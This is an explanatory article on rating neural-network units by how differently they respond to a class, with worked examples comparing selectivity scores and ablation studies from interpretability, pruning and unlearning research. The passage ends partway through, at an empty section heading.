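# Scoring neurons by how differently they respond to a class, and why such scores can misjudge importance

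## What a neuron score is meant to tell

A neuron score rates how strongly a neuron in an artificial neural network is associated with a category of input, such as photographs of ski resorts, sentences in German or recordings of sirens. A common method compares the neuron's activity on inputs from the category with its activity on all other inputs. Researchers use these scores to find neurons worth examining, and engineers use them to choose neurons to weaken or delete. Both groups often treat a high score as a sign that the network depends on the neuron, but that inference needs separate evidence because the score measures only activity.

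### Units, activations and class scores

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into another list, which becomes the input of the next layer. Each neuron produces one number in a layer's output, called the neuron's activation for the given input. To compute it, the neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, a number set during training, then adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. One widely used function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

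*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with three incoming activations, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, and outputs about 0.67. A second neuron, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a sum of about −3.02, so ReLU sets its activation to 0.

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, slide a small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture to produce a grid of activations called a feature map. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) use "unit" to mean a single neuron in an ordinary network and an entire feature map in a convolutional one. They average the values in each feature map to get one activation per image.

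A classifier's last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A hypothetical classifier sorts photographs into scenes, one of which is "ski resort". The layer just before its output has three units, which respond to snow, trees and glare respectively. The table gives the units' average activations and the weight that connects each unit to the ski-resort score.

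| Unit | Average on ski-resort photographs | Average on all others | Difference | Weight to the ski-resort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Trees | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Glare | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

The score for an average ski-resort photograph is 2.0 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 0.5 + 3.0 × 0 = 3.5. For an average photograph of anything else, it is 0.8. We also assume that the glare unit has zero weight in every other class score.

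### The procedure and its uses

Scoring units by their activations takes four steps.

1. Run the network on class inputs and on non-class inputs, and record every unit's activation.
2. Compute one number per unit from the two sets of activations, for instance the difference between their averages.
3. Rank the units by that number.
4. Treat the units at the top as the important ones for the class.

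In the invented classifier, glare ranks first, snow second and trees last. The ranking does not use the weights in the last column of the table.

Gong, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, follow the same four steps on real image networks. Their aim is unlearning, which means removing one class from a trained network while keeping the others, for example after a legal request to delete data. For each filter, they take the highest activation anywhere in the image, average this peak over images of the unwanted class and over images of the remaining classes, and subtract. They then sort the filters in a layer by this difference and weaken a chosen fraction from the top. They call the criterion "layer-local" and present this as a strength because it lets the method fit networks of any depth.

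Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) apply the same approach to language models in *Dissecting Language Models*. They measure how far each neuron's activations are from zero on text the model should forget and on text it should retain. They then divide the first measurement by the second and set the neurons with the highest ratios to zero.

Other work uses activation statistics to interpret a model without changing it. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) looks for class-specific neurons in a general-purpose audio model. For each class of sound, it measures the share of recordings on which a neuron's activation is positive. A neuron that is active for only a few classes counts as specific to them.

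A third use is pruning, which removes units from a network to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs. Pruning targets the bottom of the ranking, where the units look dispensable. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) ranks the units in each layer by how dispensable they look, but it also ranks them by how sensitive the task is to their removal. The second ranking protects units that the first alone would discard.

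The four steps are appealing mostly because they take little computation. Recording activations requires only forward passes, which means running the network as usual. Many alternatives need gradients, which measure how the output would change if each weight or activation changed slightly, and computing them takes an additional backward pass through the layers. Retraining a network without a unit, or without a class, takes far more computation still. Once a researcher has stored the activations for a labelled dataset, scoring the units for another class takes only arithmetic.

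*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) presents an unlearning method that scores units in the late layers by their response to the images to be forgotten, without even comparing it with their response to other classes. The method needs no labels, no gradients and none of the data the network should keep. In a single-round setting, it removed a class from ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, in under 0.6 seconds.

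### Selectivity in brain cells

Neuroscientists were rating neurons by what they respond to most before deep learning existed. They long studied the brain one cell at a time, partly because they could do little else with their instruments, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They usually showed an animal a set of stimuli and noted which made the cell fire most.

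In *Direction and Orientation Selectivity of Neurons in Visual Area MT*, Albright (1984) recorded from 110 neurons in a motion-sensitive region of the macaque brain. He moved slits, spots and fields of dots across a screen in 16 directions, five times each. Among the numbers he used to summarise each cell's tuning was an index of directionality, which depends on how weakly the cell responds to motion opposite to its preferred direction. Many later papers compute such an index as the difference between the preferred and the opposite response, divided by their sum. *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating* uses the same formula to compare responses to touch on the two sides of the body, and selects neurons for further analysis when the index is above 0.3 or below −0.3.

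Morcos and colleagues adapted the index to artificial networks by replacing directions with classes and firing rates with average activations.

Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014) note in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* that investigators using electrodes often chose a cell because it had reacted to a test stimulus during their search. A simple index works well for such cells. Newer imaging methods record every cell in view, selective or not, and there the index can mislead. When Mazurek and colleagues simulated ten noisy trials of a cell with no orientation preference, a closely related index came out at 0.58 on a scale where 0 means no selectivity. This happened because the stimulus with the largest response counts as the preferred one, even when only noise made it the largest. Network researchers also score every unit without selecting any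 first, although averaging over thousands of inputs leaves much less noise than averaging over ten trials.

The index came from neuroscience, along with a habit of explaining a system through its individual neurons. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that measuring selectivity encourages people to assume that a neuron is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that researchers too rarely check this. According to Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, neuroscientists first explained how the brain represents objects by pointing to cells that respond to faces. They later turned to what many cells carry jointly and how other regions read it out.

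### Three meanings of importance

People who call a unit "important" for a class may have any of three questions in mind.

Does the unit respond differently to the class? Step two of the procedure answers this directly, at least as far as averages go.

To test whether the class can be predicted from a unit's activations, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that receives only those activations and predicts the label. The difference between the unit's average activations for class and non-class inputs is an unreliable guide to the result. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for every non-class input and either 0 or 2, equally often, for class inputs. Both averages are 1, so the difference is zero, yet the activation is enough to identify the class without error. Conversely, the averages can be far apart while individual activations vary so much that a single one is weak evidence of the class.

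Whether the network needs the unit for the class depends on what later layers do with the unit's activation. Neither averages nor probes measure this.

Hu and colleagues distinguish information that is present in a network from information that later computations use, and write that selectivity and causal contribution "answer different questions". Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear example in a network trained to count objects in images. Near the output, a probe could read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but replacing the activations there with those from another image no longer changed the answer.

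Ranking neurons by how they respond to a class can select different neurons than ranking them by their effect on the output. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two such rankings in language models. One is based on how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about which kind of prompt the model has received. The other is based on how much less probable the correct answer becomes when the neuron is suppressed. The two can disagree because only the second calculation involves the model's output. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses a similar pair of measures for networks that process DNA sequences. It uses activations to describe what a unit detects, and a separate relevance score, traced back from the output, to capture how later layers use the unit for each class.

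### Ablation as the check

The usual way to test whether a network needs a unit is ablation, which means fixing the unit's activation at a constant value, running the network again and measuring how much worse it performs. The constant is normally zero or the unit's average activation. Morcos and colleagues tried both and chose zero, because using the average hurt performance more. They changed the activations, not the weights, and in convolutional networks they set the whole feature map to zero at once.

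In the invented classifier, ablating the snow unit lowers the ski-resort score for an average ski-resort photograph from 3.5 to 0.5. Ablating the tree unit lowers it to 3.0, and ablating the glare unit, which has the highest activation-based score, leaves it at 3.5.

Ablation has become the standard check because it is an intervention. A correlation between activation and class can arise for many reasons, but a drop in accuracy after ablation shows that the unit's activation made a difference. The test is also easy to carry out. Barrett and colleagues note that a researcher can silence any unit in an artificial network and observe the effect on all the others, whereas silencing one chosen neuron in the brain is technically difficult. Feucht and Bau mention a real scene classifier in which removing a single snow unit reduced accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent.

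A large effect from ablating a unit is easier to interpret than a small one. If several units carry the same information, ablating one of them may have no effect even though the information is essential, a problem that Leavitt and Morcos (2020) stress in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. They add that ablation can show only how a network performs without a unit it had during training, not whether it needed to develop such a unit. Hu and colleagues note that in language models, later components can also partly compensate for a missing one.

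### Two assumptions behind the ranking

The move from a high score to an important unit depends on two assumptions.

Scoring units one at a time assumes that each can be judged without the others in its layer. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives two cases where this fails. If two units always have the same activation and it is informative about the class, both score high, although the network could do without either one if the outgoing weights were adjusted. Two units can also both score zero because each is uninformative alone, yet together determine the class, for instance when the class is present exactly when only one of them is on.

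The other assumption is that a layer can be judged without the layers that follow it. This fails for the glare unit, whose outgoing weights are zero. In a deep network, a unit can also feed strongly into units that themselves have little effect on the output. *NISP* (Yu et al., 2017) therefore defines a unit's importance as the sum of the importances of the units it feeds in the next layer, each multiplied by the absolute value of the connecting weight.

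UnAct illustrates how much this second assumption depends on the network's design. Muizz and colleagues start from the view that "activations show which internal units the model actually uses". In ResNet-18, they score the feature maps that feed directly into the final classifier, so little besides the classifier's weights affects how a unit contributes to the output. The path is less direct in a vision transformer, a different kind of image network. Each neuron's activation is multiplied by its outgoing weights and added to a running sum that many layers share, and the network rescales this sum before it reaches the classifier. When Muizz and colleagues weakened the neurons that the activation score selected in this network, it could still recognize the unwanted class almost as well as before. They replaced the score with one that multiplies each activation by the neuron's direct effect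 on the class score, which can't be calculated without the outgoing weights.

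## How scores are computed, and why they disagree

Many formulas measure how differently a unit responds to a class, and they often pick different units from the same recorded activations. In an extreme case, *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used four scores to find neurons that respond to frightening, happy or sad scenes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes in images and text. The overlap between any two selections, meaning the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one, was between 0 and 3 per cent. Researchers therefore have to choose a formula before they can test whether high-scoring units are important.

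Two invented units show how the scores differ. Both receive the same 10,000 inputs, 100 of which belong to the class. Unit U outputs 1 on 10 of the class inputs and 10 of the others, and 0 on the rest. Unit V is active on every input. Its activations are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 on class inputs and 4 on the others, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both groups.

### Comparing averages

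The selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience divides a difference by a sum:

index = (m₁ − m₀) / (m₁ + m₀)

Here m₁ is the unit's mean activation on its preferred class (the one with the highest mean), and m₀ is its mean activation on all other classes. If activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0, when every class produces the same average, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. Unit U averages 0.1 on class inputs and about 0.001 on the others, so its index is 0.98. Unit V's index is (5 − 4) / (5 + 4), or 0.11.

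Doubling all of a unit's activations leaves the index unchanged, but adding or subtracting a constant changes it. Subtracting 3 from every activation of unit V changes its means to 2 and 1 and triples its index to 0.33. The unit still separates the class from the rest as well as before, and the next layer could cancel the shift by adjusting the constants its neurons add to their weighted sums.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the index, which is that it is low for a unit with a little information about every class. Suppose a unit's average activations for ten classes are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, with hardly any spread within each class. One activation is then enough to identify the class, but the index is only 0.33 because it is calculated from the highest average, 10, and the average of the other nine, 5.

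A standardised mean difference divides by the spread instead of the sum. Neuroscientists call it d prime, written d′, and one common version in statistics is Cohen's d:

d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / s

For unit V, s is 0.5 and d′ is 2. Unit U has a much larger spread on class inputs than on the others, so its d′ depends on how s combines the two spreads. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, which examines brain cells that respond to faces, averages the two variances (the squared standard deviations) and takes the square root, giving unit U a d′ of 0.46. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) scores the units of an artificial network for faces, scenes and tools. It averages the two spreads directly, which gives 0.60. Zhou's formula weights each variance by its number of inputs, so the 9,900 non-class inputs, nearly all at 0,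 dominate the calculation. Unit U's d′ is then 2.27, higher than unit V's. Zhou used the same number of images for each class, so the weighting made no difference there, but it matters whenever the class is rare.

Adding a constant to all activations, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change d′. d′ fully summarises the separation between the two sets of activations only if both sets are normally distributed with equal spread, and unit U's activations are far from that.

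### Treating a unit as a detector

Other scores use a threshold and count every activation above it as a detection. Precision is the share of detections that are class inputs. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of class inputs that the unit detects. The false-positive rate is the share of non-class inputs that the unit detects. With any threshold between 0 and 1, unit U has a precision of 10/20, or 0.5, a recall of 10/100, or 0.1, and a false-positive rate of about 0.001.

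Many researchers calculate precision only among a fixed number of inputs with the highest activations. This is quick, and people can check it by looking at the images. But it ignores every class input further down the list, so a unit that responds strongly to a handful of unusual class members can get a perfect score. About 12 of unit V's 20 highest activations should come from class inputs, for an expected precision of 0.61.

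Maximum informedness takes the whole dataset into account. It tries every threshold and keeps the highest value of

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

where specificity is the share of non-class inputs that stay below the threshold. This equals recall minus the false-positive rate, so a useless unit scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Unit U reaches only 0.10. Unit V does best with a threshold of 4.5, halfway between its means, which 84 per cent of class inputs and 16 per cent of the others exceed. Its maximum informedness is 0.68.

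The area under the ROC curve, or ROC area, covers all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random class input produces a higher activation than a random non-class input, counting ties as half. For unit U, the class input has the higher activation about 10 per cent of the time and ties about 90 per cent of the time, which gives 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Unit V scores 0.92. The ROC area depends only on the order of the activations, so squaring them all would leave both results unchanged.

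Neither informedness nor the ROC area depends on how rare the class is, because both compare the share of class inputs above a threshold with the share of other inputs above it. That makes results comparable between datasets, but it can hide a large number of false detections. About 84 class inputs exceed unit V's best threshold, but so do about 1,570 others, so 95 per cent of its detections are wrong.

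### Measuring information about the label

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits and adds up −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability:

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

Y is the label and T is the activation sorted into a few bins. In the example, 1 per cent of inputs belong to the class, so the uncertainty about the label, H(Y), is only 0.081 bits. Knowing whether unit U is on or off reduces it by 0.005 bits.

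Unit V's mutual information depends on the bins. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) uses two bins, with the boundary at 0 for ReLU networks. Unit V is always on, so its mutual information is zero with that boundary. With the boundary at 4.5, it is 0.016 bits, more than three times unit U's.

Mutual information counts information about any class, so the unit with ten evenly spaced averages would score high with enough bins. But it has no sign, so a unit that falls silent for a class can score as high as one that fires for it. *INTENSE* (2026), a method that uses mutual information to link brain cells to behaviour, therefore needs a separate filter to exclude cells that become less active in response. In hippocampal recordings from animals exploring an open space, INTENSE and a regression model selected largely different cells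 for speed of movement. Of the 72 cells that only the regression model selected, 45 were less active at higher speeds.

*Opening the black box of neural nets* (Roxlo and Reece, 2018) divides mutual information by the square root of H(T) × H(Y), so that two variables that determine each other score exactly 1. This reverses the order of the two example units. Unit U is nearly always off, so it has little entropy, and its normalised score is 0.12. Unit V, split at 4.5, scores 0.07.

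Amjad and colleagues also propose an information-theoretic counterpart to the selectivity index, called Kullback-Leibler selectivity:

max over y of D(P(T | Y = y) ‖ P(T))

D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution P is from the distribution Q. It is the sum of P(t) log₂(P(t)/Q(t)) over all bins t. The formula computes the divergence of the unit's activations on each class y from its activations on all inputs, then takes the largest value. Unit U is on for 10 per cent of class inputs but only 0.2 per cent of all inputs, so its divergence for that class is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.002) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.998), which is 0.56 − 0.13, or 0.43 bits.

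Mutual information is the average of these divergences over all classes, weighted by how common each class is. Kullback-Leibler selectivity is their maximum, so it is never lower than mutual information, and it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. However, it scores each unit only on the class with the largest divergence. Amjad and colleagues point out that if one class is particularly easy to recognize, every unit in a layer might get its score from that class, and the ranking would not reflect whether the units separate the other classes.

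### Rare firing, baselines and spread

| Score | Unit U | Unit V |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| d′, using the average of the two variances | 0.46 | 2.00 |
| Precision among the 20 highest activations | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Recall among the same 20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| ROC area | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Mutual information, unit on or off | 0.005 bits | 0 bits |
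| Mutual information, V split at 4.5 | 0.005 bits | 0.016 bits |
| Kullback-Leibler selectivity, unit on or off | 0.43 bits | 0 bits |
| Kullback-Leibler selectivity, V split at 4.5 | 0.43 bits | 1.59 bits |

Unit U has a high index because it rarely fires. Its average activation on non-class inputs is almost zero, so even a small average on class inputs is large by comparison. The index doesn't reflect how many class inputs produced that average, so ten activations of 1 count the same as a hundred of 0.1.

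Unit V has a low index because its baseline activation of about 4, present whatever the input, makes the sum in the denominator large. The baseline does not affect how well the unit separates the class, which depends on the gap between the means relative to the spread. If unit V had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 0.5, its index would still be 0.11, but d′ would fall from 2 to 0.2 and the ROC area from 0.92 to 0.56.

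Ranking by the index therefore tends to put quiet units at the top and constantly active ones at the bottom. This may suit a researcher who wants units with an obvious preferred class, but it is a poor way to find the units whose activations best separate the class from the rest.

### Supposed object detectors in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several of these scores on AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Out of about 1.3 million photographs, they used the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They scored 233 units in the last convolutional layer, conv5, and 2,738 and 2,239 units in the next two layers, fc6 and fc7. These two layers are fully connected, so each unit receives input from every unit in the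 layer before.

Bolei Zhou and colleagues had earlier found "object detectors" in such networks. They took the 60 images that activated a unit most and called the unit a detector if more than 75 per cent showed the same kind of object. Gale and colleagues approximated this measure with ImageNet's labels. They also computed the selectivity index, maximum informedness and recall at perfect precision. The last of these is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does. A unit that scores 1 on it would be a "grandmother cell", neuroscientists' name for a hypothetical cell that responds to only one object.

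In fc7, 1,487 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in the three layers was close to being a grandmother cell. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a unit in fc7 that responds to monarch butterflies. This unit had an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97, yet at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92 per cent of the monarchs did.

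Unit 1199 in fc6, for example, has a precision of 0.98 and an index of 0.92, so it easily qualifies as a monarch detector under the earlier criterion. Of its top 60 images, 59 are monarchs, but these are only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the data. The unit's activations on monarchs range from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39, and 72 monarchs don't activate it at all. Like the invented unit U, it outputs 0 on most inputs (more than four fifths of all the photographs). Gale and colleagues note that the share of zeros strongly influences the index.

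A lower threshold catches more monarchs, but also many more other images. The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, also responds to monarchs, and Gale and colleagues report a "false-alarm rate" of over 99 per cent for it, meaning that over 99 per cent of the images above its best threshold show something else. Its false-positive rate as defined above cannot exceed 9 per cent, since informedness is recall minus that rate. But 9 per cent of some 720,000 other images is about 65,000, compared with 1,241 monarchs. By these counts, at most about 98 per cent of detections are wrong, so the reported figure is slightly too high, though the unit would clearly be useless for picking out monarchs at that threshold.

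This result is weaker evidence against object detectors than it looks. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the images show monarchs, and with a class that rare, even a unit that separates it well will produce mostly wrong detections at the threshold that maximises informedness. Unit V's detections are also mostly wrong, with a class several times as common. The low recall at perfect precision is stronger evidence, because it means that any threshold high enough to exclude all other images catches only a small part of the class. Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a question of terminology. Under one standard they consider reasonable, a unit is a detector if, at some threshold, it detects most images of the class and its correct detections outnumber its false alarms. They conclude that the hidden layers contain no object detectors, only units that respond to unknown features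 somewhat more common in one class.

The scores also agreed poorly with each other. Across units, the index had a correlation of 0.38 with precision, 0.14 with maximum informedness, and 0.09 with recall at 95 per cent precision. One unit in fc6 had an index of 0.93, but only one of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to its preferred class.

The index did not clearly separate a unit's preferred class from other classes. In fc7, units had an average index of 0.848 for their preferred class and 0.831 for the runner-up. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the most common class among its top images was the orangutan. If a unit is inactive on most inputs, any class that occasionally activates it stands out against its low overall average.

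Gale and colleagues also showed people images that another network had generated to activate each unit as strongly as possible. Fewer than 5 per cent of the units in conv5 and fc6 had images in which at least 80 per cent of viewers saw a common object. Among those units, the object matched the class with the highest index for none in conv5 and for 19 per cent in fc6.

They found similar disagreement in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, where they examined units that another method, Network Dissection, had identified as bus detectors because their active areas overlapped enough with the buses in the pictures. One VGG-16 unit had an average activation of 132 on buses and 16 on everything else, which gives an index of 0.78. It was active on 99 per cent of the buses, but also on 64 per cent of the other images, and fewer than half of the 100 images that activated it most showed buses.

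### How rare classes mislead scores

Rare classes cause trouble for more than detectors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applied two simple checks to 18 of the scores that researchers use to judge whether a description such as "dogs" fits a unit. Many of these scores are also used to rank units for a class. The first check removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it. The second added the label to random inputs until about twice as many had it. Both changes make the labels fit the unit less well, so a reliable score should fall.

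Several common scores often didn't. When half of the labels were missing, the plain difference between averages fell noticeably for only 60 per cent of real units, and the ROC area for 53 per cent. Precision among the top-activating inputs never fell when labels were added, because extra labels can't turn a correct detection into a wrong one. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure recall, since they predict the unit's activation from the label and not the other way round.)

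The main cause was rarity, as unit V shows. If 50 of its 100 class inputs lose their labels, the other 50 still average 5. The 50 unlabelled inputs are counted with the 9,900 non-class inputs and raise that group's average only from 4 to 4.005. The difference between the averages therefore falls only from 1 to 0.995, and the ROC area only from 0.921 to 0.919. Such changes are much easier to detect for classes that make up more than about 10 per cent of the inputs.

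Five scores passed both checks, including the ordinary correlation between activation and label, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose correct description they knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer, and tested whether each score was higher for correct descriptions than for wrong ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for the ROC area and 0.70 for the difference between averages. The difference between averages may have done worse partly because it depends on each unit's scale, which makes it hard to compare between units.

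However, the two invented units have similar correlations with the label, 0.22 for unit U and 0.20 for unit V, so correlation does not establish which is better. Unit V separates the groups far better on average, but its many high activations on non-class inputs lower its correlation when the class is this rare. Oikarinen and colleagues present their checks as a minimum requirement, and a score that passes them can still suit some purposes better than others.

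### Choices that change a ranking

Even after choosing a formula, a researcher has to make decisions that can reorder the units.

Several scores need a threshold. Treating a unit as on whenever its activation is positive works for units that are usually silent, but it gives no information about a unit such as V. Language activation probability entropy, a score for language-specific neurons, has the same limitation because it uses the share of words or word pieces on which a neuron is positive. One of Zhou's four scores avoids a fixed cut-off by measuring how often a neuron is among the most active 1 per cent in its layer, but this makes the score depend on the activity of the layer's other neurons.

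The number of bins can matter less. When Amjad and colleagues repeated their calculations with finer bins, the rankings within each layer stayed similar enough that their removal experiments gave much the same results. In one network whose units always output values between 0 and 1, two bins were too coarse to show that Kullback-Leibler selectivity increases from the first hidden layer to the second, but four were enough.

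Scores also differ in how they reduce a feature map to one number. Morcos and colleagues take the average, whereas Gong and colleagues take the peak. Suppose a map has 100 positions. For images with a small bird, it is 20 at one position and 0 elsewhere, and for images of grass it is 0.5 everywhere. The average is 0.2 for birds and 0.5 for grass, so the unit appears to respond more to grass. The peaks are 20 and 0.5, so by that measure it appears to respond more to birds.

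In language models, the choice is which position in the text to record activations at. Zhou used the last position of the prompt, before the model begins its answer, and also tried the first position of the answer. At the answer's first position, a probe on the input to the first layer could already identify the emotion with 66 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 25 per cent. This was because the first word of the answer stated the emotion and the probe detected that word, not because the model had recognized the emotion that early. At the last position of the prompt, the same probe was no better than chance.

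A neuron's score also depends on which inputs the class is compared with. Two of Zhou's scores divide a difference between averages by a measure of spread, but one compares frightening scenes with neutral ones, and the other compares frightening scenes with all the images together. A neuron that responds to any emotional scene can score high on the first and low on the second. The mix of non-class inputs has a similar effect on every score. For example, a unit for dogs looks more selective when the other photographs show furniture than when they show wolves.

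Negative activations are a problem for the selectivity index in particular. If a unit averages 1 on the class and −0.5 on the rest, the index is 1.5 / 0.5, or 3, which is well outside its range. If the averages are 1 and −1, the denominator is zero and the index is undefined. ReLU units never output negative numbers, but units in many newer designs do, including the neurons that Zhou scored. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they subtract a cell's resting activity from its response. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* handles this by setting the index to 1 if a cell's response is positive for faces and negative for houses, and to −1 in the opposite case.

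*Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021), which looks for units that respond most strongly to certain distances in a picture, uses absolute values instead. This keeps the formula usable, but a unit that averages 1 for one distance and −1 for all others then gets an index of 0, even though the two averages are about as far apart as their sizes allow. Scores such as d′ and the ROC area can handle negative responses without modification.

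Finally, a unit's score is inflated if it is computed on the same data used to select the unit. Suppose 1,000 units have no preference for the class, and a researcher scores each on 100 class inputs and 9,900 others. The best unit will have a d′ of about 0.3 by chance, but its expected d′ on new inputs is zero. Choosing each unit's preferred class after seeing the averages creates a similar bias, which is why the depth-estimation work also calculates the index expected from random responses.

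The remedy is to select units on one part of the data and measure them on another. *The first comprehensive case study of early-emerging prosopometamorphopsia*, a brain-imaging study of a person to whom faces look distorted, uses three of its four scanning runs to find the 10 per cent of locations in each region that respond most to faces over objects, then measures their selectivity in the fourth. It repeats this with each run left out in turn. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise recommend judging a unit's description on data that were not used to come up with it.

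Zhou divided the images into three separate sets: 844 for computing the scores, 280 for deciding how many neurons to keep, and 280 for the final test. Zhou also checked how much the selection depended on the particular images, using a list of 256 fear neurons that combined all four rankings. Lists produced from random resamples of the 844 images overlapped with the original by 59 per cent on average. When Zhou instead divided the images into five parts and compared the resulting selections with one another, the overlap was only 20 per cent.

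## What happens when high-scoring units are removed

Researchers have tested whether high-scoring units are important by ablating them and comparing the damage with the scores. The two best-known tests, both from 2018, seemed to give opposite results. One measured the damage averaged over all classes, and the other measured the damage to the most affected class.

### Selectivity and overall damage

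Morcos and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They computed every unit's selectivity index on test images, then clamped the units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the test loss rose. Loss is the error measure that training minimises, and it depends on how much probability the network assigns to the right answer.

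They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective feature maps did no more harm than ablating unselective ones. These comparisons pool units from different layers, which causes separate problems. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

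Morcos and colleagues also compared selectivity with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights. Engineers use the L1 norm to prune networks because it predicts fairly well how much harm removing a filter will do. Selectivity was unrelated to the L1 norm in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated with it in the CIFAR-10 network. If selectivity also predicted this harm well, we would expect a positive correlation.

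Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance. They also suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying such units to understand networks could mislead researchers. The evidence for harm comes partly from networks trained with batch normalization, which standardises each unit's activations and usually improves results. These networks had less selective units and were less affected by the removal of many units. This is weak evidence about selectivity itself, because batch normalization also changes much else. Only later experiments changed selectivity directly, by retraining networks. Morcos and colleagues also cautioned that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not hold for units that detect simpler features.

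Morcos et al. (2018) mainly studied why some networks do well on new data and others don't. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks with various settings and removed more and more units from each, a procedure called cumulative ablation. Networks that kept their accuracy longer also tended to be more accurate on test images, with a rank correlation of 0.914. So in a good network, most single units matter little to overall performance, and there is little difference in importance for a score to predict.

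### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), but recorded accuracy separately for each class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of photographs showing 365 kinds of scenes. They ablated a unit by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero, so that it always output zero.

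One unit in the last convolutional layer (conv5) of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in conv5 lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when ablated, although no unit in the three convolutional layers examined lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

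Zhou and colleagues then removed several units for each class, repeatedly ablating whichever remaining conv5 unit reduced accuracy on that class most. Removing five units this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. This shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units, but not that an activation-based score would find them, since Zhou and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy.

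In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing more selective units tended to do less overall damage, as in the earlier study, but cause a larger loss for each unit's worst-hit class. The L1 norm was the only measure tested that rose with both kinds of damage.

Selectivity was less good at predicting which class ablation would hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of the network from different random starting weights. They used three copies to fit a classifier that predicted this class from a unit's selectivity for all 365 classes. On units from the other two copies, the classifier was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for uniform guessing. The scores therefore contain information about the damage, but the classifier was still wrong for most units.

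### Taking the worst of 365 classes

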